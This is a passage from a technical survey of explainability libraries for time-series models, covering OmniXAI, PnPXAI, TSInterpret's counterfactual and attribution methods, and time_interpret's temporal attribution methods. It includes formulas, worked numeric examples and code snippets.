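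$$c\cdot\max\big(0,\; s(x') - \tau\big) \;+\; \frac{1}{\gamma}\sum_t |x'_t - x_t| \;+\; w\sum_t |x'_t - x'_{t-1}|$$

Here $s$ is the model's anomaly score and $\tau$ is the threshold. The first term penalises an altered series that the model still considers anomalous, the second penalises distance from the original, and the third penalises jumps between neighbouring steps. Apart from the model's score, only the third term depends on the order of the readings.

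By default, however, the third term has almost no effect, because its weight $w$ is 0.001, while $1/\gamma$ is 1. If the search lowers a single reading by 2 in an otherwise flat stretch, the distance term rises by 2, but the two resulting jumps of 2 each add only 0.004. The third term therefore does little to prevent such isolated notches, which a person reading the signal would find implausible. A user who wants smoother counterfactuals can raise the weight.

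The basic explainer estimates derivatives by changing each value slightly and running the model again. This would probably fail on the tutorial's detector, whose score changes only when a reading crosses the threshold. A small change to nearly any reading leaves the score the same, so the search has no direction to follow. The method can work on a smoother model, but it takes a lot of computation. The defaults allow five rounds of up to 1,000 steps, so a 150-reading window could need 750,000 model runs if each step takes one extra run per reading. The explainer returns nothing if it finds no counterfactual.

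### Which tasks OmniXAI covers

Höllig and colleagues, who wrote the competing library TSInterpret, say OmniXAI supports time series only for anomaly detection on univariate data and has no methods specific to time series. Yang and colleagues say it offers SHAP and MACE for both anomaly detection and forecasting. The two papers appeared within a year of each other, so a later release doesn't explain the disagreement.

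Salesforce's documentation supports the broader claim for SHAP, but it contradicts itself on MACE:

| Explainer | Anomaly detection | Forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | Yes, with a tutorial | Yes, but with no tutorial |
| MACE | Yes, with a tutorial | Yes in the reference pages, no in the tutorial |
| Basic counterfactual | Yes | Yes in the reference pages |

Salesforce's MACE tutorial, *Counterfactual explanation on time series anomaly detection*, says in its opening lines that the method is only for anomaly detection. The threshold, one of MACE's main settings, applies to an anomaly score, and the documentation doesn't explain what it would mean for a forecast. Whether MACE works for forecasting is therefore unconfirmed, and users would need to test it on their own model before relying on it.

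Höllig and colleagues are too strict about the number of channels. The `Timeseries` class holds one or more, and the plotting command draws up to 25 by default. They are right about the published examples, though, which all use a single channel. They are also largely right that the methods are not specific to time series. SHAP is a general method, and MACE began as a method for tables. Salesforce adapted MACE but still calls both methods "tabular explainers" in one tutorial, *TimeseriesExplainer for time series anomaly detection*.

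Explaining forecasts with SHAP also involves some guesswork. A forecast may cover the next 24 hours, but the user must specify which number to explain. A user named simelise found no forecasting example and asked whether the model should return one prediction per window, and whether it should be for the next time step. The reference pages specify only "predicted values". The natural solution is to write a function that returns the forecast for one chosen hour and to run the explainer again for each additional hour.

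The documentation lists no classification mode for time series. This is a serious gap for medical use, where a model often has to assign a recording to one of several diagnoses. Because SHAP needs only a number for each window, a user could supply the probability of one diagnosis as the anomaly score. The calculation would be valid, but the plots and settings would be mislabeled, and the user would have to repeat the process for every class.

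Nobody seems likely to close these gaps soon. Version 1.3.1 was still the latest release on PyPI in October 2026, and a 2025 listing, Ecosyste.ms' *pypi.org "Explainable" keyword*, already described it as almost two years old. The last release with new features, 1.3.0, added an experimental tool that uses ChatGPT to turn SHAP and MACE results into prose, but only for tabular data. OpenTrain AI's *OmniXAI* page recorded a change to the repository in June 2026, so the code is not entirely abandoned, but such a change can be as small as a corrected typo. Users who install the package from PyPI still get the 2023 version.

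### PnPXAI: choosing the method automatically

OmniXAI's user has to know which methods to ask for. PnPXAI, short for plug-and-play explainable AI, takes over that choice. According to KAIST, its "Auto Explanation" mode detects the structure of the model, recommends compatible methods and evaluates the results. Four components share the work:

- **The detector** traces the model's graph, which is the chain of operations that turns an input into an output. From this it can tell whether the model contains, for example, convolutional layers or attention. It works on PyTorch models.
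- **The recommender** takes the methods that suit the type of data and the methods that suit the architecture, and keeps those on both lists. Grad-CAM, for instance, drops out if the network has no convolutional layers.
- **The evaluator** scores each explanation. OpenXAIProject's *PnPXAI* page on GitHub groups its measures under correctness, continuity and compactness. Continuity concerns how much an explanation changes when the input changes slightly, and compactness how few inputs carry most of the attribution.
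- **The optimizer** adjusts the settings of a method by grid search, which means trying every combination from a fixed list and keeping the one with the best score.

The recommender helps a beginner avoid methods that cannot run on a given model, but it cannot determine whether a method suits a heart recording. Every method in PnPXAI's table for time series is a general one, and the recommender only narrows down that list, so it cannot suggest a method specific to time series. Much of the underlying code comes from Captum and from Zennit, a library for layer-wise relevance propagation.

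The optimizer may be more useful for time series, where settings such as the baseline matter so much. With three baselines and four step counts for Integrated Gradients, it would compute and score twelve explanations. However, if the score is a poor measure of explanation quality, the optimizer may choose poor settings.

One of PnPXAI's correctness measures is the area between perturbation curves. To compute such a measure, the software hides the inputs one by one, from highest attribution to lowest, and records the model's output after each step. It then repeats the process in the reverse order. If the ranking is good, the output falls quickly in the first run and slowly in the second, which leaves a large area between the curves.

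The earlier three-step series $(2, 1, 3)$ with the model $F = x_1 x_3 + x_2$ shows what such a score can miss. With a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gave $(3, 1, 3)$. With the average of the series as the baseline, it gave $(0, -1, 2)$. If the evaluator hides values by setting them to zero, the runs look like this for both explanations:

| Values hidden | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
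| Output, highest attribution first | 7 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Output, lowest attribution first | 7 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The differences between the rows are 0, 5, −1 and 0, so a simple version of the measure gives both explanations a score of 4. The score depends only on the ranking of the inputs, and both explanations rank the second step last. But one explanation gives the first step as much credit as the third, while the other gives it none. A grid search using this score could not distinguish between the two baselines.

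The choice of filler is another weakness. An evaluator that hides readings by replacing them with zeros gives higher scores to explanations that predict how zeros affect the model. If zero is an unusual value in the series, the optimizer could choose the settings that best describe the model's reaction to an artificial signal. Also, once a search has picked the settings with the highest score, that score is no longer an independent check on the explanation. A careful user would evaluate the final choice with a different measure or on inputs that the search did not use.

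### The evidence for PnPXAI

The PnPXAI paper presents two medical cases, one on the liver and one on the kidneys, and a fraud detection case from finance. The kidney case comes closest to time series because it uses intensive-care records, which hospitals collect over hours and days. But the model is a feed-forward network that takes 79 features as a flat list, so an attribution can rank those features but can show when something happened only if a feature encodes the time, such as "highest value on the first day". The case therefore offers no evidence about how well the explanation methods work on a raw signal.

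The developers also surveyed 31 people to support their claim that the framework is effective. A survey is a reasonable way to learn whether users like a tool and can operate it, though 31 people is a small sample. It cannot show whether the explanations are faithful to the model, especially for time series, where users rarely notice a wrong explanation.

PnPXAI is younger than OmniXAI and appears to be better maintained. PyPI listed version 0.1.4 in May 2026, and KAIST provides the code under the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. Such a low version number usually means that commands may still change between releases, so anyone who builds a medical or industrial system on PnPXAI should pin the version they use.

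### What "supports time series" can mean

Support for time series varies among other general libraries. *XAI-Lib*, from the XAI Project, a European research initiative, offers the strongest form, a dedicated method. This method, LASTS, explains a prediction through subsequences, which are stretches of the series. It is the library's only method for time series, and the documentation mentions practical examples only for tables, images and text.

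OmniXAI's support for time series is mostly a wrapper around general algorithms. Its SHAP explainer, for example, cuts the training data into windows, passes them to a general algorithm and attaches the timestamps to the result. This saves work and prevents mistakes, but it doesn't change how the algorithm handles temporal order.

Seldon's Alibi library has a wrapper around the same `KernelExplainer`. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* guide presents it as a method for tables, and the reference data must have one row per sample and one column per feature. A user can lay out a 150-reading window as a row of 150 columns, run Alibi on it and put the scores back in order afterwards. With the same reference windows and enough samples, the scores should match OmniXAI's. OmniXAI advertises time series support and Alibi does not, but the difference is that OmniXAI rearranges the data for the user. If Alibi's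 developers called this time series support, they would mean only that the software accepts the input's shape.

The same workaround applies to Microsoft's InterpretML, which Höllig and colleagues list as supporting only tabular data. Their 2022 comparison found no time series support in Alibi, InterpretML or IBM's AIX360, all of which had seen some development in the preceding year. IBM has since added versions of LIME and Integrated Gradients for time series to AIX360. The developers adapted how the general algorithms perturb or display a series but kept the underlying calculations, so these versions fall between wrappers and dedicated methods.

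## TSInterpret: explanations for time series classifiers

TSInterpret explains only models that classify time series, such as a network that labels heartbeats normal or abnormal. Höllig, Kulbach and Thoma wrote it at the FZI Research Center for Information Technology in Karlsruhe, Germany, and first published it in 2022. It contains six methods designed for time series, while Captum contains none.

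### The case for a separate library

By 2022 many explanation methods existed for time series, but Höllig and colleagues argued that practitioners could hardly use them. Some lacked open code, and others lacked a convenient interface or plots. The code for LEFTIST, a method they later adopted, was distributed as a zip file on Dropbox.

TSInterpret's developers compared 21 general explainability libraries and found only three that handled time series: OmniXAI, H2O and wildboar. Wildboar is mainly a tool for training models on temporal data, but it also includes a few counterfactual methods. The developers also wanted a library that draws plots, since raw series are hard to read.

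The TSInterpret paper's claim that general explanation methods transfer badly to time series relies mostly on a 2020 experiment by Ismail and colleagues. Temporal Saliency Rescaling (TSR), one of TSInterpret's six methods, also came from that experiment.

### One base class, two functions

Every method in TSInterpret inherits from the class `InterpretabilityBase`, which requires two functions, `explain` and `plot`. Below it, the developers sort the methods by output, which is either an attribution or an example series, and then by mechanism, such as gradients or perturbation. Each method has its own `explain`, but methods with the same kind of output share a `plot`. Attributions appear as a heatmap over the signal, and counterfactuals as a second line next to the original. A new counterfactual method can therefore use the existing `plot`.

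The methods share plots, with a few exceptions. LEFTIST's scores run from −1 to 1 and TSR's from 0 to 1. The same colour would mean different things for each, so the developers gave the two methods different colour maps.

A complete explanation takes four lines:

```python
from TSInterpret.InterpretabilityModels.Saliency.TSR import TSR
explainer = TSR(model, item.shape[-1], item.shape[-2])
scores = explainer.explain(item, labels=label, TSR=True)
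explainer.plot(item, scores)
```

The second line passes in the model and the two dimensions of the series, time steps and channels. This is a small difference from Captum, which doesn't have users specify which axis is time.

TSInterpret works with PyTorch, TensorFlow and scikit-learn, but not every method works with all three. TSInterpret's *Algorithm Overview* gives the details:

| Method | Output | Channels | Models | Needs training data |
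|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMTE | Counterfactual | Many | All three, or any black box | Yes |
| NUN-CF | Counterfactual | One | All three | Yes |
| TSEvo | Counterfactual | One or many | PyTorch, TensorFlow | Yes |
| SETS | Counterfactual | One or many | TensorFlow | Yes |
| LEFTIST | Attribution | One | All three, or any black box | Yes |
| TSR | Attribution | Many | PyTorch, TensorFlow | No |

The last column matters in medicine because a hospital that buys a trained model without the patient records it was trained on can use only TSR. Even if the hospital has the records, a counterfactual may contain part of another patient's recording, which raises a privacy concern.

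Peter and colleagues count ten further methods that TSInterpret wraps, including Integrated Gradients and Occlusion. The code for these methods comes from Captum, SHAP and tf-explain, a TensorFlow library, so the results depend on those libraries' code. Peter and colleagues found that TSInterpret's Integrated Gradients gave different results from another library's version on the same ECGs.

### COMTE: swapping whole channels

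COMTE comes from supercomputer management, where monitoring software records hundreds of quantities at once. *Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning on Multivariate Time Series Data* (Ates, Aksar and colleagues, 2020) uses recordings with up to 839 channels. An engineer can't compare two such recordings by eye, so COMTE looks for the few channels that determine the class.

The user picks a target class, such as "healthy" for a run that the model has labelled a memory leak. COMTE then does the following:

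1. It finds the training examples nearest to the recording, among those that belong to the target class and that the model classifies correctly.
2. It takes one of these examples and copies some of its channels, each at full length, into the recording.
3. It looks for the smallest set of copied channels that raises the target class's probability to 0.95.
4. It repeats this for several training examples and returns the best result.

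In symbols, the altered recording is $x' = (I - A)\,x + A\,d$, where $x$ is the original, $d$ is the training example and $A$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for each channel to swap and a 0 for each channel to keep. COMTE minimises

$$\max\big(0,\; 0.95 - f_c(x')\big)^2 + \lambda\,\max(0,\; k - 3)$$

where $f_c$ is the model's probability for the target class, $k$ is the number of swapped channels and $\lambda$ weights the two terms. Up to three swaps cost nothing. A solution always exists, because swapping every channel turns the recording into the training example.

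With 839 channels, there are $2^{839}$ possible sets of channels to swap. Ates and colleagues prove that finding the best set is NP-hard, so a fast exact algorithm is unlikely to exist. COMTE therefore uses two heuristics. Greedy search tries each channel, keeps the swap that helps most and repeats. Hill climbing starts from a random selection, makes small random changes and keeps those that don't make the result worse. If hill climbing fails, COMTE uses greedy search instead.

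COMTE returned two channels for the memory leak. One counted memory allocations, as an engineer would expect. The other counted successful allocations of very large memory blocks, which a leak does not necessarily cause. The group concluded from this explanation that the training data probably contained too few runs with fragmented memory.

SHAP returned 187 features for the same recording, but this comparison favors COMTE because SHAP has no penalty for long explanations and was scoring 11 statistics for each channel, such as the mean and the 75th percentile. A better test used simple models that relied on fewer than ten known channels. COMTE and SHAP included only channels that the model used in their explanations, while LIME sometimes included irrelevant ones.

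COMTE can't locate an event in time, because it always swaps a channel from start to finish. Ates and colleagues argue that using real channels guarantees a realistic explanation, but this holds only for each channel alone, not for the combination. In an ECG, lead II always equals lead I plus lead III, so if COMTE replaces lead II but keeps leads I and III, the result is a recording that no set of electrodes could produce.

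### The nearest unlike neighbour

Delaney, Greene and Keane (2020), in *Instance-based Counterfactual Explanations for Time Series Classification*, also start from a training example but copy only a segment of it. Their method, Native Guide, handles one channel. It first finds the nearest unlike neighbour, the closest training series from a different class. It then copies the segment of the neighbour that most influences the model's classification into the original series at the same time steps. If the class doesn't change, it lengthens the segment and tries again. In the worst case, the segment grows to the full length of the series and the result is the neighbour itself.

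Delaney and colleagues find the influential stretch with class activation mapping, which computes the importance of each time step from the last layers of certain convolutional networks. For other models, they blend the original with the neighbour, shifting the blend toward the neighbour until the class changes. They align similar shapes before blending, so two peaks at slightly different times become one peak instead of two half-sized ones.

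In the original paper, "NUN-CF" is a simple comparison method that returns the neighbour unchanged, but TSInterpret uses the name for all three versions: the plain neighbour, the blend and the copied segment. Anyone reporting "NUN-CF" results should therefore state which version they used.

The Dublin researchers compared Native Guide with the method of Wachter et al., which minimises the distance to the original series while pushing the model's prediction towards the new class. On heartbeats, Wachter et al.'s method produced erratic spikes. One detector of unusual data flagged 50% of its heartbeat counterfactuals and 16% of Native Guide's, while another flagged 28% and 26%. Across the five datasets, Native Guide nearly always did at least as well, but the size of its lead depends heavily on the detector.

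Its quality also depends on the available neighbours, and two of the five datasets had fewer than 30 training series. In *What-If Explanations Over Time*, a survey of counterfactual methods, Schlegel and Seidl (2026) warn that neighbour-based methods favour common patterns and may overlook rare but valid alternatives. This could be a problem in medicine, where the rare pattern may be the important one.

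### TSEvo, and two answers for one series

TSEvo, the TSInterpret team's own method, uses an evolutionary search, so it can produce values that appear in no training example. It keeps a population of candidate series and repeats three operations: mutation alters part of a candidate, crossover combines parts of two candidates, and selection keeps the candidates that score best.

Selection has to balance several goals, such as changing the class, staying close to the original and altering few time steps. TSEvo looks for Pareto-optimal candidates instead of combining these goals into one score. A candidate is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on every goal and better on one. The user can then receive several counterfactuals with different strengths. Schlegel and Seidl point out that the search takes a lot of computing time because every generation requires many runs of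 the model.

The explanation depends on the method, as a small example shows. Suppose a model classifies a series as abnormal if its highest value exceeds its last value by more than 2. The series $(1, 5, 1, 2)$ is abnormal because $5 - 2 = 3$. The nearest normal series in the training data is $(2, 3, 1, 2)$, whose most influential step is its peak of 3.

| Method | Possible counterfactual | Change |
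|---|---|---|
| NUN-CF, plain neighbour | $(2, 3, 1, 2)$ | First value up by 1, peak down by 2 |
| NUN-CF, copied segment | $(1, 3, 1, 2)$ | Peak down by 2 |
| TSEvo | $(1, 4, 1, 2)$ | Peak down by 1 |
| TSEvo | $(1, 5, 1, 3)$ | Last value up by 1 |

All four counterfactuals are valid. NUN-CF can only lower the peak to 3, because that is the neighbour's value there. TSEvo can find the smaller change to 4, and it can also leave the peak alone and raise the end of the series. A doctor who saw only the NUN-CF result would conclude that the peak was too high, while one who saw only TSEvo's last result would look at the end of the recording. The model uses both the peak and the end of the series, so a single counterfactual explains only part of its prediction.

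If this series were one channel of a larger recording, COMTE would replace the whole channel, even though the first value does not affect the model's decision.

### SETS: counterfactuals from recurring shapes

A shapelet is a short pattern that recurs in a set of time series and helps to tell the classes apart, such as a sharp dip that appears only in abnormal heartbeats. It can occur anywhere in a series. *Shapelet-Based Counterfactual Explanations for Multivariate Time Series* (Bahri, Filali Boubrahimi and Hamdi, 2022) introduces SETS, a method based on shapelets.

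SETS first mines the training data for shapelets and keeps those that occur in only one class. It also records when each one usually occurs. To turn a series of class A into class B, it then takes one channel at a time:

1. It removes the shapelets typical of class A, one by one, and fills each gap with the values of the nearest training series from class B.
2. It inserts the shapelets typical of class B at the times when they usually occur.
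3. It stops as soon as the model answers B. If no single channel is enough, it combines the changes from several.

The result from SETS is easier to discuss than a list of altered readings, because each change adds or removes a recognisable shape. SETS fails if the model relies on something spread over the whole series, such as a slow upward trend, because no single shape captures it.

Bahri and colleagues tested SETS on a network that predicted the strength of the next solar flare from recordings of the sun's magnetic activity. They used 1,354 recordings, each with 60 time steps, and capped the search for shapelets at four hours. The median SETS counterfactual was 86 units from the original, measured by total absolute change, compared with 837 for Native Guide and 2,148 for COMTE. Native Guide was at a disadvantage because it accepts only one channel, so they had to join all the channels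 end to end.

One detector flagged 82% of COMTE's counterfactuals as unusual and only 6% of those from SETS. That fits the idea that the channels COMTE swaps in are inconsistent with the ones it keeps. But another detector flagged under 1% of COMTE's counterfactuals, so the evidence is mixed.

Their count of altered time steps is less reliable because it contradicts their comparison of altered channels. They report that COMTE altered an average of 159 time steps, which would be fewer than three whole channels of 60 steps. Yet they also write that COMTE changed significantly more channels than SETS, which changed 2.62 on average.

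Newer work suggests that good multichannel counterfactuals are still difficult to generate. Seifi, Ibrahimi and colleagues (2025) write in *GenFacts* that existing methods often produce invalid, implausible or unintuitive results. They propose a competing method that trains a generator of realistic series, and report 18.7% better plausibility on radar gestures and handwriting.

### LEFTIST: LIME on segments

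LEFTIST applies LIME to a single channel. Its units are equal, non-overlapping segments of the series being explained. TSInterpret's *LEFTIST* page describes them as shapelets with a fixed length and position, but they have little in common with the recurring patterns in SETS.

LEFTIST applies LIME's procedure to segments of a time series instead of words or image patches. Segments that support the prediction get positive scores, and those that count against it get negative scores. Höllig and colleagues describe the method as based on SHAP or LIME, which differ in how they weight the altered copies of the series.

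If LEFTIST cuts a heartbeat of 140 readings into ten segments, it has to fit ten coefficients instead of 140, and there are only 1,024 possible combinations of segments. tsCaptum's chunks extend the same idea to many channels and have the same weaknesses as LEFTIST's segments.

Höllig and colleagues ran LEFTIST and NUN-CF on the same normal heartbeat. LEFTIST gave the first segment the highest score. NUN-CF changed the class by altering the drop at the beginning and replacing the drop at the end with a rise. Both methods mark the beginning as important, but only NUN-CF clearly marks the end. The example does not show which explanation is closer to the model's reasoning, because nobody knows the ground truth for this heartbeat.

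### Temporal Saliency Rescaling

TSR is an add-on for other attribution methods. Ismail and colleagues designed it to correct these methods' tendency to mark nearly every channel at an important time step, so it scores time steps and channels separately:

1. The base method, such as Integrated Gradients, computes an attribution map $R(X)$ for the series $X$.
2. TSR sets all channels at time step $t$ to zero, computes the map again and adds up the absolute changes across the whole map. The total is the time score $\Delta_t$.
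3. It masks channel $i$ and adds up the changes in the same way, which gives the channel score $\Delta_i$. To save time, it does this only for time steps whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. The final score for channel $i$ at step $t$ is the product $\Delta_i \times \Delta_t$.

TSR measures changes in the attribution map, while ordinary occlusion measures changes in the model's output. In a linear model, plain derivatives are the same for every input, so masking never changes the map and TSR gives every value a score of zero. Deep networks are not linear, but the example shows that a low TSR score doesn't prove the model ignores a value.

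The 2020 paper is also ambiguous about step 3. The text of the algorithm masks channel $i$ at the single time step $t$, but the formula next to it masks the channel for the whole series. Suppose channel A is $(2, 1, 1)$, channel B is $(1, 1, 2)$, and the model adds A's first value to B's last. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline correctly gives 2 to each of those values and nothing to the rest. Applying TSR to this map gives:

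| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel A, whole channel masked | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Channel B, whole channel masked | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Channel A, one step masked | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Channel B, one step masked | 0 | 0 | 4 |

Masking whole channels creates two false signals, A at step 3 and B at step 1, because both channels matter at some step and both steps matter for some channel. Masking one step at a time avoids this error but takes far more computation. For a recording with 12 channels and 1,000 steps, the whole-channel version needs about 1,012 extra attribution maps, while the step-by-step version needs up to 13,000, depending on the threshold. With Integrated Gradients at 50 points per map, even the whole-channel version takes more than 50,000 passes through the network.

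### The experiment behind it

Ismail and colleagues built 70 artificial datasets from ten designs and seven kinds of background noise. They added 1 to each informative cell for one class and subtracted 1 for the other, except in one group of designs where the signal had the same value for both classes and only its position differed. In some designs the informative cells formed a box, whose position was either fixed or different for each sample. In others the signal occupied only a few time steps or a few channels, under 5% of all cells.

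They trained four models: an LSTM, an LSTM with an attention mechanism that looks back at earlier inputs, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. To test an attribution map, they masked the cells with the highest scores and measured how much accuracy fell. Masking usually creates unrealistic data, but they could refill the cells with fresh noise from the process that generated the data. They also measured how much of the attribution fell on informative cells (precision) and how much of the signal the map captured (recall).

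The model's architecture affected both measures more than the choice of attribution method did. For the temporal convolutional network, the combined score for precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, was as follows:

| Attribution method | Fixed box | Moving box |
|---|---|---|
| Plain derivatives | 0.331 | 0.225 |
| SmoothGrad (derivatives averaged over noisy copies) | 0.294 | 0.241 |
| DeepSHAP (DeepLIFT with several baselines) | 0.344 | 0.288 |
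| Plain derivatives with TSR | 0.399 | 0.335 |

TSR raised the score of plain derivatives by about a fifth on the fixed box and by half on the moving one. The gain is clear, but 0.399 is still poor for a task where the model was right more than 95% of the time. TSR didn't help SmoothGrad, perhaps because the noise in SmoothGrad's maps hides the changes TSR measures. All these figures come from the group that invented TSR.

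In another part of the experiment, the group fed the network the same 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits in different layouts. The attribution maps were clear when the pixels were arranged as one channel of 784 steps, but already harder to interpret with two channels of 392 steps. The problem therefore seems to start as soon as the data has a channel axis as well as a time axis. The group calls the mathematical reason an open question.

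The Dublin group's 2024 test of chunking supports the general finding, since Shapley values for single readings also located the planted signal poorly. Grouping readings into chunks helped a great deal, so part of the failure comes from scoring readings one at a time. The group's average precision figures don't separate errors in time from errors between channels, so they don't show whether newer models still blur channels together. XTSC-Bench, a benchmark built on TSInterpret, includes six of Ismail and colleagues' synthetic datasets, so users can repeat such tests on their own models.

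### Classification only, and often one channel

In 2022, the developers planned to add measures of explanation quality and support for forecasting. The documentation still describes TSInterpret as a library for classification, and Peter and colleagues found no quality measures in the library. Users who want to explain a forecast of electricity demand or a continuous risk score need a different tool.

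Even for classifiers, the number of channels limits the choice of method. LEFTIST and NUN-CF accept only one channel, so they can't explain a model that reads a 12-lead ECG. COMTE, TSEvo, SETS and TSR can, though SETS doesn't work with PyTorch models. Of the other three, only TSR returns an attribution for each reading. COMTE and TSR are meant for several channels. With only one, COMTE has no other channels to choose from and would just return the training example.

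The library's future depends on very few people. According to Ecosyste.ms, which tracks open-source projects, it received two commits in the year to June 2026, and one developer had made 401 of its 447 commits. Peter and colleagues still rated TSInterpret highly for maintenance and documentation in their survey. They ran the survey's search in December 2025, shortly after the library's latest update. A team that adopts TSInterpret gets working code but may have to fix problems itself.

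## time_interpret: methods that respect the order of time

TSInterpret explains how a model classified a complete recording. Many models instead produce a new output at every time step, such as an hourly risk score, and an explanation of one output should not draw on later readings. The Python library time_interpret has several methods that exclude those later readings. *Time Interpret* (Enguehard, 2023) presents the library as an extension of Captum. It includes explanation methods, datasets for testing them, metrics that score explanations (including two made for time series, mask information and mask entropy), and ready-made networks.

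Peter and colleagues surveyed six libraries and found that time_interpret had the most methods designed for time series. They counted nine, all of which accept several channels, out of 18 methods in total. The rest are general methods, some of which Enguehard included for language models. One of these, LOF-LIME, may still help with time series. It works like LIME but gives less weight to altered copies that look unlike real data.

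Enguehard wrote time_interpret without knowing about TSInterpret, which had appeared the year before, but recommends TSInterpret in a footnote. The two libraries have no time-series-specific method in common, so anyone comparing DynaMask with Temporal Saliency Rescaling on the same model has to install both and learn two sets of commands. Later developers have begun to build on existing work. For example, Islam (2026) made time_interpret a requirement of *tslens*, a library for explaining forecasts.

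### Time Forward Tunnel: cutting off the future

Time Forward Tunnel is an adapter that fits around any Captum method. For each time step $t$, it cuts the series off after $t$, runs the method on what remains and keeps only the score of the last step. If $A$ is the method and $x_{1:t}$ is the series up to step $t$, the score is

$$\mathrm{TFT}(A)(x)_t = A(x_{1:t})_t$$

The code adds one layer to an ordinary Captum call:

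```python
from captum.attr import IntegratedGradients
from tint.attr import TimeForwardTunnel

explainer = TimeForwardTunnel(IntegratedGradients(model))
scores = explainer.attribute(x, baselines=0, task="binary")
```

The tunnel assumes that the input's axes are examples, time steps and channels, in that order. If the user passes an ECG with channels first, as PyTorch's convolutional networks expect, the tunnel cuts off leads instead of time steps. time_interpret checks only that several inputs have the same length along the assumed time axis, which does not catch this mistake.

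The `task` setting lets the tunnel explain whichever class the model predicts at each step. If the prediction changes from "stable" to "deteriorating" at 3 a.m., the scores before 3 a.m. explain "stable" and the later ones explain "deteriorating". A heatmap of these scores combines explanations of two classes, so a user who wants to follow one class through the night needs to fix the target.

The three-step series $(2, 1, 3)$ and the model $F = x_1 x_3 + x_2$ show what the tunnel does to the scores. The model needs three values, so zeros stand in for readings that have not arrived yet. Ordinary Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives $(3, 1, 3)$. With the tunnel around it, the calculation goes as follows:

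1. After the first step, the input is $(2, 0, 0)$ and the output is 0. The first reading has no effect while $x_3$ is zero, so it scores 0.
2. After the second step, the input is $(2, 1, 0)$ and the output is 1. The second reading scores 1.
3. After the third step, the input is $(2, 1, 3)$ and the output is 7. Integrated Gradients gives $(3, 1, 3)$, and the tunnel keeps only the last score, 3.

The result is $(0, 1, 3)$, which sums to 4 instead of 7. The missing 3 is the first reading's half of the product $x_1 x_3$. The first reading affects the output only once the third arrives, and by then the tunnel has already fixed the first reading's score at 0.

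### Temporal Occlusion and Temporal Integrated Gradients

Temporal Occlusion hides only the last reading. *What went wrong and when?* (Tonekaboni, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) compares this approach with the paper's own method, FIT. In time_interpret, the user runs Temporal Occlusion inside the tunnel, so that each reading is the last one once. In the example, hiding the last reading leaves the output at 0 the first time, lowers it from 1 to 0 the second time, and lowers it from 7 to 1 the third time. The scores are these drops, $(0, 1, 6)$, whereas ordinary occlusion gives $(6, 1, 6)$.

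Temporal Occlusion replaces the hidden reading with a fixed baseline, which is zero by default. A variant, Temporal Augmented Occlusion, draws replacements from real data. This avoids values that never occur, but it can still create unrealistic jumps, as OmniXAI's SHAP explainer can.

Temporal Integrated Gradients, Enguehard's own method, applies the same idea to derivatives. Ordinary Integrated Gradients moves the whole series from the baseline to its real values. The temporal version cuts the series off after step $t$, holds the earlier readings at their real values and moves only the last one:

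$$\mathrm{TIG}_{t,i} = (x_{t,i} - x'_{t,i})\cdot\int_0^1 \partial_{t,i} F\big(x_1, \dots, x_{t-1},\; x'_t + \alpha\,(x_t - x'_t)\big)\,d\alpha$$

Here $i$ is the channel, $x'$ is the baseline and $\partial_{t,i}$ is the derivative with respect to channel $i$ at step $t$. In the example, the first reading again scores 0 and the second scores 1. For the third, $x_1$ stays at 2 while $x_3$ rises from 0 to 3. The derivative is 2 throughout, so the score is $2 \cdot 3 = 6$.

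| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Time Forward Tunnel around Integrated Gradients | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Temporal Integrated Gradients | 0 | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The product $x_1 x_3$ contributes 6 to the output. Integrated Gradients splits this contribution between the two readings, the tunnel omits half of it, and Temporal Integrated Gradients assigns all of it to the later reading. Temporal Integrated Gradients here uses only the order in which the readings arrived, whereas Shapley values average over every possible order.

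The last row sums to 7 partly because the same zeros serve as padding and as baseline. A recurrent network needs no padding, and its output after two readings may differ from its output after the same two readings followed by a zero. In that case, the scores may not add up to the change in the output.

The formula in Enguehard's paper also sums the scores of all channels at each time step and divides by the overall size of the scores. If size means the sum of absolute values, the example becomes $(0, 1/7, 6/7)$. The code in time_interpret's *Source code for tint.attr.temporal_ig* does neither and returns a separate, unscaled score for each channel, so its results are not directly comparable with those from the paper's formula.

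These methods measure how much a reading changed the model's prediction when it arrived. That suits a nurse who wants to know what set off an alarm at 3 a.m., but it can mislead a doctor who asks in the morning why the risk is high now, because a reading from midnight may have had no effect until it was combined with a later one.

### Scores with two time axes

For a model with an output at every step, a full explanation has to say how much the reading at step $s$ mattered to the output at step $t$. That takes two time axes, so a series with T steps and N channels has $T \times T \times N$ scores. In time_interpret, the user asks for them with the setting `return_temporal_attributions=True`. The tunnel then keeps every score it computes. Around Integrated Gradients, the example gives:

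| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After step 1 | 0 | – | – | 0 |
| After step 2 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |
| After step 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |

Each row sums to the output at that time, and the missing 3 now appears in the bottom left corner. The tunnel normally returns the diagonal, $(0, 1, 3)$, but the doctor in the morning needs the last row.

For Temporal Integrated Gradients, the same setting gives numbers that are harder to interpret. The published code moves only the last reading, but it multiplies the average derivative for every reading by that reading's distance from the baseline. The last row of the example becomes $(3, 1, 6)$, which sums to 10, although the output is 7. Captum's convergence delta, which checks the arithmetic, would show an error of 3, and adding more points would not remove it. The diagonal is still correct, so users of this method should keep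 the default setting or wrap ordinary Integrated Gradients in the tunnel.

A second time axis also means many more scores. With 48 hourly readings in 31 channels, a normal explanation has 1,488 scores, while one with two time axes has 71,424. About half of these are zero because they are for readings that come after the output. A heatmap can show only one slice at a time, such as all readings for one output or one channel for all outputs.

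The library includes an artificial dataset whose right answer has this form. A Hawkes process generates events that make further events more likely for a while, as an earthquake sets off aftershocks. The rate of events of type $k$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_k(t) = \mu_k + \sum_{n} \alpha_{kn} \sum_{t^n_i < t} e^{-\beta_{kn}(t - t^n_i)}$$

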